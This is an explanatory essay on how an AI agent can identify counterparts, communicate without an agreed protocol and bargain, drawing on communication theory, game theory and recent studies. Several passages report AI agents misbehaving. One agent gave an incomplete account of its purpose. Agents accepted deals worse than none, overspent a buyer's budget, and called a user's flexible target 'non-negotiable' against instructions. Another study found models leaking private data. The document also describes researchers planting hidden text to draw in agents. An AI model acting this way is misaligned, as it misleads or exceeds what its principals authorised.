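*The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested four models on invented private records, using requests designed to make them reveal too much. The models leaked personal data in 83.3% of cases when the recipient was presented as a human user, and in 94.8% when it was presented as an AI agent. The difference almost disappeared when the models had to answer in a fixed data format.

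In a follow-up with GPT-4o, the model revealed an average of 4.2 items to an ordinary user, 4.8 to a human engineer and 5.0 to an AI agent. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, so the model may not have revealed more because its counterpart was an AI. The follow-up also found no significant effect on one of the other models, Llama 3.3 70B. Even so, an AI that decides its counterpart is another AI should check that it isn't being less careful as a result, because in a negotiation it might reveal the highest price its customer would pay.

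### Names, signatures and registries

A counterpart can declare what it is. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) published two emails whose senders described themselves as AI agents. The first sender claimed to be a copy of Anthropic's Claude that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 and orders never to claim to be human if somebody sincerely asked. This may be true, but a person could have typed the email in a few minutes, and a script could send it to thousands of people.

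The declaration is slightly more believable because the sender had little to gain from it. According to the email, websites refused bots in the same way whether or not they declared themselves. The second sender had looked at 257 online forums that require an application from new members, and reported that eight had put a request in the form to catch language models. A bot that declares itself to such a forum is likely to be rejected. But where a website welcomes AI agents, a script could gain from making the same declaration, so the declaration is much weaker evidence there.

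AI agents don't always give consistent names, either. In one of Pasquini and colleagues' runs, an agent running Grok 4.6 tried to open a connection 123 times. It gave 69 different names for its model, or 41 if variant spellings are counted together, and gave the correct name once.

A signature is harder to fake because only somebody with the agent's private key can produce it. Xu and Li describe Web Bot Auth, in which the agent's operator keeps the private key and registers a matching public key. The agent signs each request to a website, and the website checks the signature against the public key. Cloudflare runs programmes that recognise registered bots and signed agents, and Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent identifies itself to websites with a signature. Researchers have also proposed decentralised identifiers, which would let agents from different organisations check each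 other's credentials.

Suppose a request arrives with a valid signature, and the registry lists the key as belonging to a travel company. If the registry checked who was registering, the signature shows that the request came from the company or from somebody who has its key. It doesn't show whether a language model was involved, because the company could use the same key to sign requests from a script. It also doesn't show what the company wants or whether it keeps its promises.

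This is still useful to a negotiator. If the counterpart turns out to be a script, the signature shows which company to contact about changing it. The negotiator can also recognise the operator next time, so a broken promise can count against the operator. The second email to Schneier offered weaker evidence, a website where readers could verify the sender. That would show only that whoever wrote the email controlled the website.

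### What the kind of counterpart tells a negotiator

Negotiators usually care what kind of thing a counterpart is only because they want to know whether it can understand an offer, and they can often test that directly. Suppose the poster shop's AI finds a chat window on its rival's website. It could ask for the price of twelve posters if they arrive by Friday and eight if they don't. A reply that deals correctly with both cases shows that the counterpart can follow an offer with conditions. The shop's AI can then make its proposal without finding out whether it is talking to a person or a model.

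A counterpart may understand an offer but lack the authority to accept it. Suppose two hotels use the same language model to answer questions about bookings, but one authorises it to take up to 15% off stays of three nights or more, while the other allows it to quote only the listed price. A customer's AI might correctly identify the model at both hotels from its writing style, and might know that the same model has negotiated well elsewhere, but it couldn't tell from this which hotel's model could give it a discount.

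## How can two parties communicate without an agreed protocol?

The poster shop's AI could test its rival with a conditional offer because anything able to negotiate in the rival's chat window could probably read English. Other counterparts may use a data format or language the AI has never seen. Computer scientists have worked out when an AI can still get what it wants from such a counterpart, and how many failures to expect first. Philosophers and economists have studied how two parties can settle on a meaning when neither starts with one.

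### A user, a server and a referee

Claude Shannon's theory of communication deals with noise on the line and assumes that the sender and receiver already agree on a protocol. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) drops this assumption. In one example, a computer has to print a document on a printer whose format it doesn't know, and the page comes out wrong even though every bit arrives correctly.

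Their model has a user, which wants something, a server, which may be able to help, and an environment, which contains everything else, such as the document and the printed page. In each round, each of the three uses its current state and the messages it has just received to produce a new state and new messages. An imaginary referee then decides, from the environment alone, whether the user is achieving its goal. In the printer example, the referee compares the page with the document.

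In this model, the referee ignores the messages between the user and the server, so a message's meaning is what it gets done. Goldreich and colleagues trace the idea to philosophers such as Wittgenstein, who imagined a builder calling out "slab!" and an assistant bringing one. Likewise, the café's AI could use a new supplier's ordering system without knowing what the codes on the order form stand for, as long as the right coffee arrives.

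Three terms do most of the work in the theory:

- A server is helpful if at least one user strategy would achieve the goal with it, whatever state things are in at the start.
- Sensing is the user's ability to tell, from what it can see for itself, whether it is making progress towards the goal.
- A universal user achieves the goal with every helpful server in some class, without knowing in advance which one it has met.

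Sensing gives the user a yes or no, and it must be both safe and viable. It is safe if a failing user eventually gets a "no", and viable if the "no" answers eventually stop when the user follows the right strategy. Juba's *Compatibility among Diversity* points out that a sensor that always gives "yes" is viable but unsafe, while one that always gives "no" is safe but not viable.

### Trying and checking

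Suppose an office has one of two printers. The first prints every 0 and 1 as it receives them, and the second swaps them. A user that can't see the page has no strategy that works for both, because whatever comes out right on one printer comes out wrong on the other. A user that learns whether the page was right can send the document as it is and, if the page is wrong, swap the digits in everything it sends from then on.

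Goldreich and colleagues extend this to any number of formats. The user lists all possible strategies and starts with the first. It gives each strategy a grace period to recover from earlier mistakes, and moves to the next if sensing indicates a failure after that.

This works because safe sensing prevents the user from staying forever with a failing strategy, and viable sensing means the list contains a strategy that the user will never have cause to abandon. If sensing sometimes wrongly indicates failure, the user can go through the list in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that it tries a good strategy again.

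The list of strategies can include every possible computer program, so the method covers formats that nobody has thought of yet. It can also be extremely slow, because the number of failures depends on how far down the list the right strategy comes, so it helps to put the most likely ones first. Goldreich and colleagues present the method as proof that the problem can be solved at all, and don't recommend building such a system. The survey *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022) says that their line of work can guide the design only of simple systems, such as a server talking to a printer. That is a fair comment on the method, but the theory's limits apply to more sophisticated systems too.

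The guarantee also depends on the user being able to recover from its mistakes. If the supplier's system permanently blocks anyone who sends three orders it can't read, it isn't helpful in the required sense, because no strategy works once the café is blocked. Goldreich and colleagues show that resetting the server and exploration can both reduce the damage. A reset keeps an early mistake from affecting later attempts, and exploration means testing a strategy on small cases that don't matter. The café's AI could order a single bag of coffee in each format before ordering a month's supply in any of them.

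### When is sensing necessary?

Juba reviews a theorem about goals that the user has to achieve just once, such as printing one contract. Under this theorem, the user can succeed with every server in a set if and only if it has sensing that is safe for the whole set and viable with each server in it. Sensing is necessary because a user that reliably succeeds must have a rule for when to stop, and that rule is a form of sensing.

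For a goal that repeats indefinitely, sensing is sufficient but not always necessary. Suppose a shop wants a daily notice to appear on a partner's website, and it doesn't matter what else appears there. The shop's AI sends the notice in the first format on its list on the first day, in the first two formats on the second day, and so on. Once it reaches the right format, the notice appears every day, although the AI never finds out which format worked. This method wouldn't suit a café ordering coffee, because the café would have to pay for every order that got through.

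Goldreich and colleagues also prove that if a user's sensing promptly catches failures with every helpful server, it must do so with every other server too, including one that is trying to deceive the user. A server counts as helpful if it helps some user, not necessarily this one. For any deceptive server, there could be another that treats this user identically but does honest work for anyone who starts each message with a very long string. The second server counts as helpful, and it can fool any check that the first can. An AI therefore can't settle for a weaker check just because it knows that its counterpart serves other customers well.

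Sometimes the user can't check the result by looking at it, as when a small computer asks a powerful one to solve a problem that the small one can't solve. The user can then ask further questions, chosen so that a server that gave a wrong answer would almost certainly contradict itself. Juba describes a version in which the user obtains a record of every step of the calculation and checks some steps at random. Neither method works for a supplier's claim that it will still be delivering coffee next year, because there is no calculation to check.

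The server may also have a goal of its own, such as getting paid. Goldreich and colleagues show that both sides can then succeed if each uses a universal strategy for its own goal and that strategy is also helpful to the other side. They leave open when such strategies exist. The helpfulness condition can easily fail in practice. For example, if the café's AI tries hundreds of formats, the supplier's security software may flag the search as an attack.

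### What a secret prefix costs

A universal user can't always be fast. Suppose a server ignores every message that doesn't start with a certain string of ℓ bits. The server is still helpful, because a user that knows the string only has to put it at the start of each message. A universal user doesn't know the string in advance, so it has to search for it, and Goldreich and colleagues prove how long the search can take.

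Suppose somebody picks the prefix at random from the 2<sup>ℓ</sup> possible ones. Until the user hits on it, the server sends back nothing, just like a server that never answers anyone. The user therefore gets no clue about which prefix to try next. In m rounds it can try at most m prefixes, so

P(the user has found the prefix within m rounds) ≤ m / 2<sup>ℓ</sup>.

If m is 2<sup>ℓ−1</sup>, this probability is at most one half. In the simple case, the referee counts every round without success as an error, so with probability at least one half the user makes 2<sup>ℓ−1</sup> errors. This gives

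expected errors ≥ ½ × 2<sup>ℓ−1</sup> = 2<sup>ℓ−2</sup>.

This is an average over all prefixes, so for any user there is at least one prefix that leads to at least this many errors. For a 40-bit prefix, the length of five typed characters, the bound is 2<sup>38</sup>, or about 275 billion errors. At a thousand attempts a second, that many errors would take almost nine years.

The general bound is lower because some referees suspend judgement for long periods, so m rounds without success may contain only about √m errors. The bound then becomes ½ × √(2<sup>ℓ−1</sup>), or 2<sup>(ℓ−3)/2</sup>, which is about 371,000 for 40 bits. The user still has to try just as many prefixes, but the referee records fewer errors.

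The proof implies that silence can't show an AI that nobody is there. Suppose the AI thinks a silent address is equally likely to be dead or to belong to a locked server, which responds only to messages with a secret 40-bit prefix. It sends a million different messages and gets no reply. Even if the server exists, the chance that one of them would have hit the prefix was less than one in a million, so the AI should still give the locked server a probability of 49.99998%. Contingency detection doesn't help either, because a locked server doesn't change its behaviour until it receives the prefix.

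Silence is much stronger evidence against a counterpart that is set up to answer strangers. Suppose the AI gives equal probability to a dead address, a locked one, and an open server that answers a plain greeting 90% of the time. After one unanswered greeting, the probability of an open server falls from 33% to about 5%, and after two it is about 0.5%. The AI can then be fairly sure that it won't get an answer by ordinary means, but it still doesn't know whether the address is dead or locked.

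### How shared structure cuts the cost

The proof assumes that every prefix is equally likely, which is right for a good password. But a string that looks like a password to a stranger may have seemed obvious to the designer. Juba and Sudan (2011), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, give the example of PostScript printers, which expect each file to start with "%!PS-Adobe", a string that wasn't chosen to keep people out. If a server does use a prefix for security, its owner intends the search to be long.

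Juba and Sudan describe the server by the users it was built for. Let Q give the probability of each kind of user that the designer had in mind, and let T be the average time that such users need to achieve their goal. The new user has its own guess, P, about the kinds of users that servers are built for. The agreement between the two is

α = Σ min{P(u), Q(u)},

where the sum covers every kind of user u. Juba and Sudan prove that a user that tries strategies drawn from P can succeed in a time that grows only as a polynomial in T/α.

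Suppose a coffee supplier built its ordering system for customers who write in English (60%), send a spreadsheet (30%) or use an old industry code (10%). The café's AI gives English a probability of 20% and spreadsheets 10%, and spreads the other 70% over formats the supplier never considered. The agreement is 0.2 + 0.1, or 0.3. If the AI picks formats at random with these probabilities, it needs between three and four attempts on average to find one the supplier planned for, even though its guess was poor.

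The AI can divide its probability among several theories of what is natural. If two engineers disagree completely about what a supplier would expect, the AI can give half the probability to each engineer's list, which at worst halves the agreement with the better list. Designers can also make their own systems easier to reach. Juba and Sudan mention the USB port on a laptop, which quickly detects whether somebody has plugged in a printer or a memory stick. They prove that a single server can serve exponentially many kinds of user in a reasonable time.

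Two parties without an agreed protocol must still rely on some common expectation. In *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, Juba and Vempala consider servers that a user cannot tell apart until it finds a strategy that works. If no single way of choosing strategies does reasonably well with all of these servers, no user can be fast with all of them.

In some simple goals, each round is a separate task. The user receives a message, replies, and finds out at once whether its reply was good enough. Juba and Vempala prove that achieving these goals is equivalent to online learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program makes a series of predictions and learns after each whether it was right. A learning method that makes at most m mistakes, and changes its rule only after a mistake, gives a universal user that makes at most m + 1 errors. Conversely,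 a universal user that relies only on this feedback gives a learning method with the same limit on mistakes.

A supplier's system might ask a buyer to confirm large orders but not small ones. Whether an order counts as "large" depends on a weighted sum of the quantity, the distance and the notice given. The buyer doesn't know the weights, but existing learning methods can find a suitable rule with a number of mistakes polynomial in the number of factors and the length of the weights in bits.

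Many other rules are hard to learn if the user is told only "right" or "wrong". Suppose the server sends 20 bits and expects 20 bits back. Each bit of the reply depends on whether a particular subset of the sent bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Juba and Vempala's bound implies that any user will make more than 500,000 errors in the worst case. If the server also points out one wrong bit after each failure, the user can learn the rule with at most 400 errors.

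A counterpart that gives reasons for a refusal is much easier to deal with than one that only refuses. If an order form returns "postcode missing", a café's AI can fix the problem immediately. If it returns "error", the AI may have to test every field. Asking what was wrong with the last message may be more useful than sending another guess.

### Building a code together

So far the server's language has been fixed and only the user has adapted. If both parties can adapt, they may be able to create a language together. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that meaningful communication needs some common ground, and that researchers call the problem of creating it between machines "emergent communication".

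The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard model in *Convention* (1969). Suppose a warehouse camera can detect whether a lorry has arrived at the north gate or the south gate, and can flash a red or a blue lamp. A loading robot from another manufacturer can detect the lamp but not the gates. Both systems get a point if the robot goes to the correct gate. The colours have no agreed meaning.

The camera has four possible rules, because it can flash either colour for each gate. The robot also has four, because it can go to either gate for each colour. If lorries are equally likely to arrive at either gate, the 16 combinations give these results:

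| Camera's rule | Robot's rule | Lorries met |
|---|---|---|
| Red for north, blue for south | North on red, south on blue | All |
| Blue for north, red for south | North on blue, south on red | All |
| Red for north, blue for south | North on blue, south on red | None |
| Blue for north, red for south | North on red, south on blue | None |
| The other 12 combinations, in which the camera always flashes one colour or the robot always goes to one gate | | Half |

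The first two rows are perfect codes, and they are equally good. Once the two systems are using one of them, neither system gains by changing its rule alone. Lewis called a pattern like this a convention, and argued that people can keep to one without ever having agreed to it.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms described in *Signals* (2010) how such a code could start even between systems that can't reason about each other. Suppose the camera has a box of balls for each gate, and each box starts with one red ball and one blue. When a lorry arrives, the camera draws a ball from the box for that gate and flashes its colour. The robot has a box for each colour, and each starts with one ball marked "north" and one marked "south". It draws a ball from the box for the colour it sees and goes to the gate marked on the ball. Both put the balls back after each turn. If the robot went to the right gate,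 each also adds another ball like the one it drew.

At first the robot is right half the time. Suppose the first lorry comes to the north gate, the camera flashes red and the robot goes north. The camera will now flash red for a northern lorry with probability 2/3, and the robot will go north on red with probability 2/3. The chance of meeting the next northern lorry is

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18, or 61%.

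The chance of meeting the next southern lorry falls to 5/12, or 42%, because the robot now tends to go north on red. The average chance rises only from 50% to 51.4%. But each success makes further successes more likely, and Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in 2009 that this process ends in one of the two perfect codes with probability 1.

That proof applies to two equally likely states. If nine lorries in ten come to the north gate, the robot may learn to go north whatever the lamp shows, and then using different colours does not improve the result. With three gates, the two systems may get stuck using one colour for two gates, as happened in about one in ten of Jeffrey Barrett's simulation runs with three states.

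The method also needs many rounds, a common interest and feedback after each attempt. The feedback serves the same purpose as sensing in Goldreich and colleagues' theory. A buyer and a seller who meet once to agree on a price have none of these in full, so they can't count on developing a code from nothing and have to start from something both already find obvious.

### Focal points and strangers

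In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two hadn't agreed on a time or place. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. In another question, two people would win a prize if both named the same side of a coin. Of 42 people, 36 chose heads. A randomly chosen pair of them would have matched about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if each person had picked a side at random.

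Schelling called such choices focal points. Heads is no better than tails, but people tend to say it first, and each expects the other to know this. A focal point depends on a shared background. The people Schelling asked lived in Connecticut, and travellers who had never heard of Grand Central might have gone to the Empire State Building.

Machine learning researchers study a similar problem called zero-shot coordination, in which AI systems that have never met must cooperate on their first attempt. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they choose the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

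AI systems often learn such games by self-play, practising with copies of themselves. Two copies will probably settle on one of the nine 1-point levers and score 1 every time, but another system trained the same way may have settled on a different one. If each system has picked one of the nine at random, they match with probability 1/9 and score 0.11 on average. Both would do better to choose the 0.9-point lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

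Other-play trains a system to find choices like this. During training, it randomly relabels whatever is interchangeable in the game, such as the nine equal levers, for one of the partners. The system looks for the strategy π with the highest average score

E<sub>φ</sub>[ J(π, φ(π)) ],

where J is the score of two strategies played together and φ is a random relabelling. A strategy that relies on "the third lever" does badly, because the partner's third lever may be a different one.

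The standard test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can give each other only a few hints. The highest possible score is 25. The table gives approximate average scores for two players. The last row is for off-belief learning, a later method by Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) that trains a system to interpret a hint by its literal content rather than by a private code.

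| Training method | With its training partner | With a stranger trained by the same method |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Other-play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| Other-play, plus practice at predicting its own cards | 24.1 | 22.1 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 |

The systems trained by self-play had become very good at using a code that only their own partners understood. The best other-play system also scored higher with people, at about 16 compared with about 9 for a self-play system.

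However, these strangers had a lot in common, because both had been trained by the same method. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed that even a shared method may not be enough, since other-play can have several best strategies that don't work with each other. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead had a system practise with a single partner in a huge number of different environments. It then cooperated with people better than systems trained by competing methods did, apparently because it had learned general habits of cooperation rather than the details of one game.

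An AI can use the same reasoning to guess how to approach an unknown counterpart. It should choose an opening that would still make sense if the counterpart had a different history, such as a plain question, a round number or an even split. Language models trained on much the same human writing probably share many focal points, but a pricing script shares none of them.

### Starting from arithmetic

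In his book *Lincos* (1960), the Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal tried to design a language that beings on other planets could learn from radio messages, with almost no shared background. The book starts with pulses that stand for numbers, then uses many examples to introduce signs for "equals", "plus" and "greater than". Later, imaginary characters set each other problems and call the answers good or bad, which is meant to teach words for asking, answering and judging.

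Lincos still depends on a receiver that knows arithmetic, looks for patterns and recognises the examples as a lesson. The sender gets no feedback for many years, if ever, so it can't tell which lessons have failed. An AI in contact with a live counterpart has an easier task, because it can ask for a sum and check the answer. A calculator would also pass that test, so a correct answer shows that the signs worked but reveals little about what the counterpart wants.

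### When the words are already shared

Most research on goal-oriented communication assumes that the parties share a language, according to *Pragmatic Goal-Oriented Communications under Semantic-Effectiveness Channel Errors* (2024). AI agents built on language models, such as those in Anthropic's market, now usually do share one, so the first format an AI tries with such an agent usually works.

Sensing is still necessary, because two parties can use the same symbols and mean different things by them. Juba mentions the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft that failed because one team's software used imperial units while another's expected metric, even though both programs could read the numbers. A café and a supplier could similarly misunderstand each other over whether "20 bags" means 250-gram bags or one-kilogram bags. The café's AI could catch this by asking for the total weight before paying.

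A shared language doesn't make a counterpart's statements reliable. "This is our final offer" could come from a script or from a person who would accept less. Whether to believe it depends largely on what the sender would gain by saying it falsely.

An exchange in October 2026 shows that understanding a counterpart is different from being able to rely on it. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky et al., 2026) describes AI agents that ran on Tencent's cloud platform and tried to answer questions about places in China. The researchers had published a preliminary report about the agents, and a message that one agent left elsewhere seemed to show that the agents had found it. The researchers then added text to the report, hidden from human readers, that offered a web data lookup service for agents. Some of the agents wrote in. In Schelling's terms, the report was a good meeting place because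 each side had reason to think the other would look there.

The researchers asked one agent, in Chinese, which model it was and whether it was in contact with others. About seven minutes later, it replied that it was an automated research agent whose operator was checking a fact about a map, but it answered neither question. When they asked about the computer it was running on, it named a Tencent system but declined to give further details, citing security reasons. It had understood the requests well enough to decide which parts to answer.

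Neither side had an accurate picture of the other. The researchers had not disclosed that they were running the service with the help of a Claude agent. The other side's agent gave an account of its purpose that was incomplete at best. The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026) reports that, according to Tencent, the agents were being used to evaluate other companies' models, though the agent may not have known this. Some of the agents also identified themselves as Claude, which Eicher and colleagues think was probably a mistake.

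The agent did have one way to protect itself, which was to check an answer independently. It asked how many entrance labels a tourist site had on the map, and reported that the service's answer, six, matched what it had found through a separate channel. It could therefore use the number without trusting the sender. The agent's account of its own purpose was harder for the researchers to check, and Tencent's statement later revealed more about that purpose than the agent had.

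## What makes an agent one that can be bargained with?

The agent on Tencent's platform understood the researchers well enough to decide which questions to answer. An AI needs more than that from a counterpart before the two can make a deal. Five conditions have to hold:

1. The counterpart cares about something the AI can affect.
2. Some outcome is better for both sides than the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they make no deal.
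3. The counterpart's conduct can depend on the AI's conduct.
4. The counterpart, or someone it reports to, has authority to settle.
5. Each side can check that the other has done its part, or can enforce the deal.

The counterpart doesn't have to be human, conscious or even honest. It may care about avoiding something, which is why threats sometimes work as well as payments. Each condition is on the list because a deal can fail when only that condition is missing.

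### A price for a month's coffee

A café can buy next month's coffee beans from a wholesaler for £900. The café's AI finds a new supplier with the same beans, who could otherwise sell them to a restaurant for £600. The café won't pay the supplier more than £900, and the supplier won't accept less than £600. Economists call these limits reservation prices. If the two agree on a price p, the café gains 900 − p and the supplier gains p − 600, so together they gain £300.

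Any price between £600 and £900 is better for both than no deal. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash worked out which one they should choose, starting from four requirements:

- No other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off.
- If the two sides' positions are the same, they gain equally.
- The units used to measure each side's gains make no difference.
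- Taking away options that the two wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the result.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four, which is to choose the outcome with the largest product of gains. Here the product is

(900 − p)(p − 600).

At £650, the product of the two sides' gains is 250 × 50, or 12,500, and at £750 it is 150 × 150, or 22,500. The product is highest at £750, so the two split the £300 equally.

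The result depends heavily on the disagreement point. If the wholesaler cuts its price to £800, the price that maximizes the product falls to £700, and the café saves £50 although nothing about the supplier or its beans has changed. The result also depends on attitudes to risk. If the supplier is so cautious that it values a gain at its square root, the product becomes (900 − p)√(p − 600), which is also highest at £700.

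### Taking away one condition at a time

The first condition can fail if the supplier is instead a relief charity whose AI has one goal, getting the beans to field hospitals by Friday, and no use for money. An offer of £600 or £6,000 would make no difference. But if the charity is short of drivers and the café can lend it a van, the two have something to trade. So the condition depends on what the café can do as well as on what the charity wants.

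An AI agent may also know too little about what its principal wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their tastes, and sent an agent to trade on their behalf. When asked which of two books its principal would prefer, an agent was right for 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented.

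The second condition fails if the wholesaler cuts its price to £580. The café now won't pay more than £580 and the supplier still won't take less than £600, so they should walk away even if both are excellent negotiators.

AI agents often fail to walk away from bad deals. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* that leading models accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal, and kept negotiating when no price could suit both sides. They attribute this to training that rewards models for being agreeable. In the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, journalists talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Such an agent agrees easily, but its principal may not want to honour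 the deal.

The supplier would fail the third condition if it had set its system to send the beans to the restaurant on Friday and gone on holiday. The supplier would still prefer £750 from the café to £600 from the restaurant, but nothing the café did before Friday would change where the beans went. An obstinate type, which is a party that makes one demand and never concedes, comes close to failing this condition because the café can only accept its demand or leave.

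The fourth condition fails if the supplier's sales agent has instructions not to go below £950, because the agent has to refuse £750 even if the company would gladly accept it. The café's AI should then ask for someone who can change the instructions. Agents also go beyond their instructions. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900.

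The fifth condition fails if the supplier wants the £750 in advance and the café has no way to make it deliver. By delivering, the supplier ends up with £750. By keeping the money and selling the beans to the restaurant, it ends up with £1,350. The café saves £150 if the beans arrive and loses £750 if they don't. If q is the probability that they arrive, paying is worthwhile only if

150q > 750(1 − q),

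which means that q has to be above 83%. The café could lower this threshold by having a payment service hold the money until delivery, or reduce the amount at risk by paying week by week.

### When both sides hide their limits

A deal can fail even if all five conditions hold, because neither side knows the other's limit. In 1983, Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple case in which a buyer and a seller each write down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, the buyer and seller trade at the price halfway between the two.

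Suppose each side thinks the other's limit is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000. In the best-known solution, a buyer with limit b writes down two-thirds of b plus £83, and a seller with limit s writes down two-thirds of s plus £250. Neither can do better on average by changing its rule alone. A café with a limit of £900 offers £683, a supplier with a limit of £600 asks for £650, and they trade at about £667. If the wholesaler's price lowers the café's limit to £800, the café offers only £617 and they don't trade, although both would have gained at £700.

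In this solution, the two sides trade only if the buyer's limit is at least £250 above the seller's. They get about 84% of the gains they could get if each knew the other's limit. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the same year that no procedure does better on average in this example, unless somebody forces the parties to take part or subsidises them. So the AI shouldn't conclude from a breakdown in talks that its counterpart was unable to bargain.

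### Why understanding a message isn't a reason to believe it

Any supplier that wanted a higher price could tell the café that it can't go below £700. Economists call messages like this cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending them and commits to nothing.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) how cheap talk becomes less informative as interests diverge. Their model fits a café considering stocking a new coffee. The supplier knows how many bags the café will sell in a month, but the café thinks any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The café wants to order exactly as many bags as it will sell, and the supplier wants it to order 10 more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the actual order and its ideal order.

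If the café believed exact figures, the supplier would add 10 to each, so the café can't take them at face value. It can still believe a vague message, such as "slow" for sales below 30 bags and "fast" for sales above 30. The café orders 15 bags if it hears "slow" and 65 if it hears "fast". When the true number is 30, the supplier would like an order of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65. Below 30 the supplier prefers the order of 15, and above 30 it prefers the order of 65, so it has no reason to lie.

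In general, if b is the supplier's bias as a fraction of the whole range, it can send N messages with different meanings only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

| Extra bags the supplier wants the café to order | Largest number of messages with different meanings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 25 or more | 1, so the message is uninformative |

An AI can believe a counterpart about matters on which they want much the same thing, such as which door the driver should use. But their interests are directly opposed on price, so the counterpart's stated limit is very weak evidence of its real one.

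AI agents do misstate such limits. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents presented a user's flexible preference as fixed in 2.9% of negotiations when they had only written instructions, and in 17.4% when they could talk to the user during the negotiation. One user described a figure as a strong target and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". The tactic had little connection with better deals.

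### Signals that only some can afford

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a signal can be believable even when interests conflict, using education as his example. If studying is harder for less productive workers, employers can set a level of education that only productive workers find worth reaching. Reaching that level then signals productivity, even if the workers learn nothing useful.

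A supplier can do something similar with a deposit. It leaves a sum D with a neutral party, which pays the money to the café if the coffee doesn't arrive. A reliable supplier fails to deliver 2% of the time, and a careless one fails half the time. Either would gain £150 from the order, not counting the deposit. The deposit separates them if the reliable supplier still profits and the careless one doesn't:

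0.02D < 150 and 0.5D > 150.

So D has to be between £300 and £7,500. A deposit of £1,000 costs the reliable supplier £20 on average and the careless one £500, so only the reliable one will offer it. The deposit also deters a supplier that could deliver but would rather keep the café's £750.

If both kinds of supplier failed equally often, a deposit couldn't tell them apart. Many apparent signs of good faith in an AI have this problem. A long, thoughtful proposal used to be evidence that somebody had spent an afternoon on it, but any language model can now write one with almost no effort. The deposit also requires a neutral party that both sides trust to judge whether the coffee arrived, and two strangers may not have one.

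### Bargaining without words

Parties that can't exchange messages can still bargain if they meet repeatedly. For example, two companies might run crawlers that copy pages from the same public archive. Each crawler can send requests gently or hard, and the archive slows down when it gets too many. The table shows how many thousand pages each crawler gets in a day, with crawler A's number first.

| | B goes gently | B goes hard |
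|---|---|---|
| A goes gently | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A goes hard | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets more pages that day by going hard, and the same is true for B. But if both go hard, each gets 1 when it could have had 3.

Repetition changes this if the crawlers care enough about the future. Let δ be the value of a page tomorrow compared with a page today, including the chance that there will be no tomorrow. Each crawler goes gently until the other goes hard, and then goes hard for good. Cooperating is worth 3 a day forever, or 3/(1 − δ). Going hard gives 5 today and 1 on every later day. Cooperation therefore pays if

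3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Under the milder rule of copying whatever the other did the day before, δ has to be at least 2/3, because a crawler that goes hard for one day gets off more lightly.

The folk theorem generalises this. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any average result, including an unequal one, that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself, which here is 1. For example, if A always goes gently and B goes hard every third day, A averages 2 and B averages 3.67, and both still do better than in a permanent fight. The crawlers still have to settle on one of many possible agreements, and they can negotiate only through their actions.

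To make an offer, A can go gently for two days while B is still going hard. With δ at 0.9, A loses 1.9 if B doesn't respond. If B starts going gently on the second day and both continue, A gains 17 overall, so the offer is worth making if the chance of that is above about 10%. B might be a script that copies A's last move. A could get the same result from a script, but could never get it to agree to anything more complicated.

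Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) describes bargaining of this kind in the trenches of the First World War, where opposing units that faced each other for months often avoided shooting to kill. Some German snipers fired at cottage walls until they had cut a hole, which showed the British both that they were holding back and what they could do if the truce ended.

If two crawlers copy each other's last move and a fault makes one crawl aggressively for a day, they will take turns retaliating until something interrupts them, so overlooking an occasional lapse is safer. The method is also legally risky for rival sellers, because a regulator may treat signals about prices as collusion.

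### Showing the code

When two agents will meet only once, neither has future dealings to protect by cooperating. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that programs can still cooperate if they can read each other's code. Each player submits a program that receives the other program's text before it chooses. One such program cooperates if that text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

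When both companies submit this program, each crawler gets 3. If one company submits a different program, the texts no longer match and the other company's crawler goes hard, so the company that switched gets at most 1. Neither company gains by switching, even though they meet only once.

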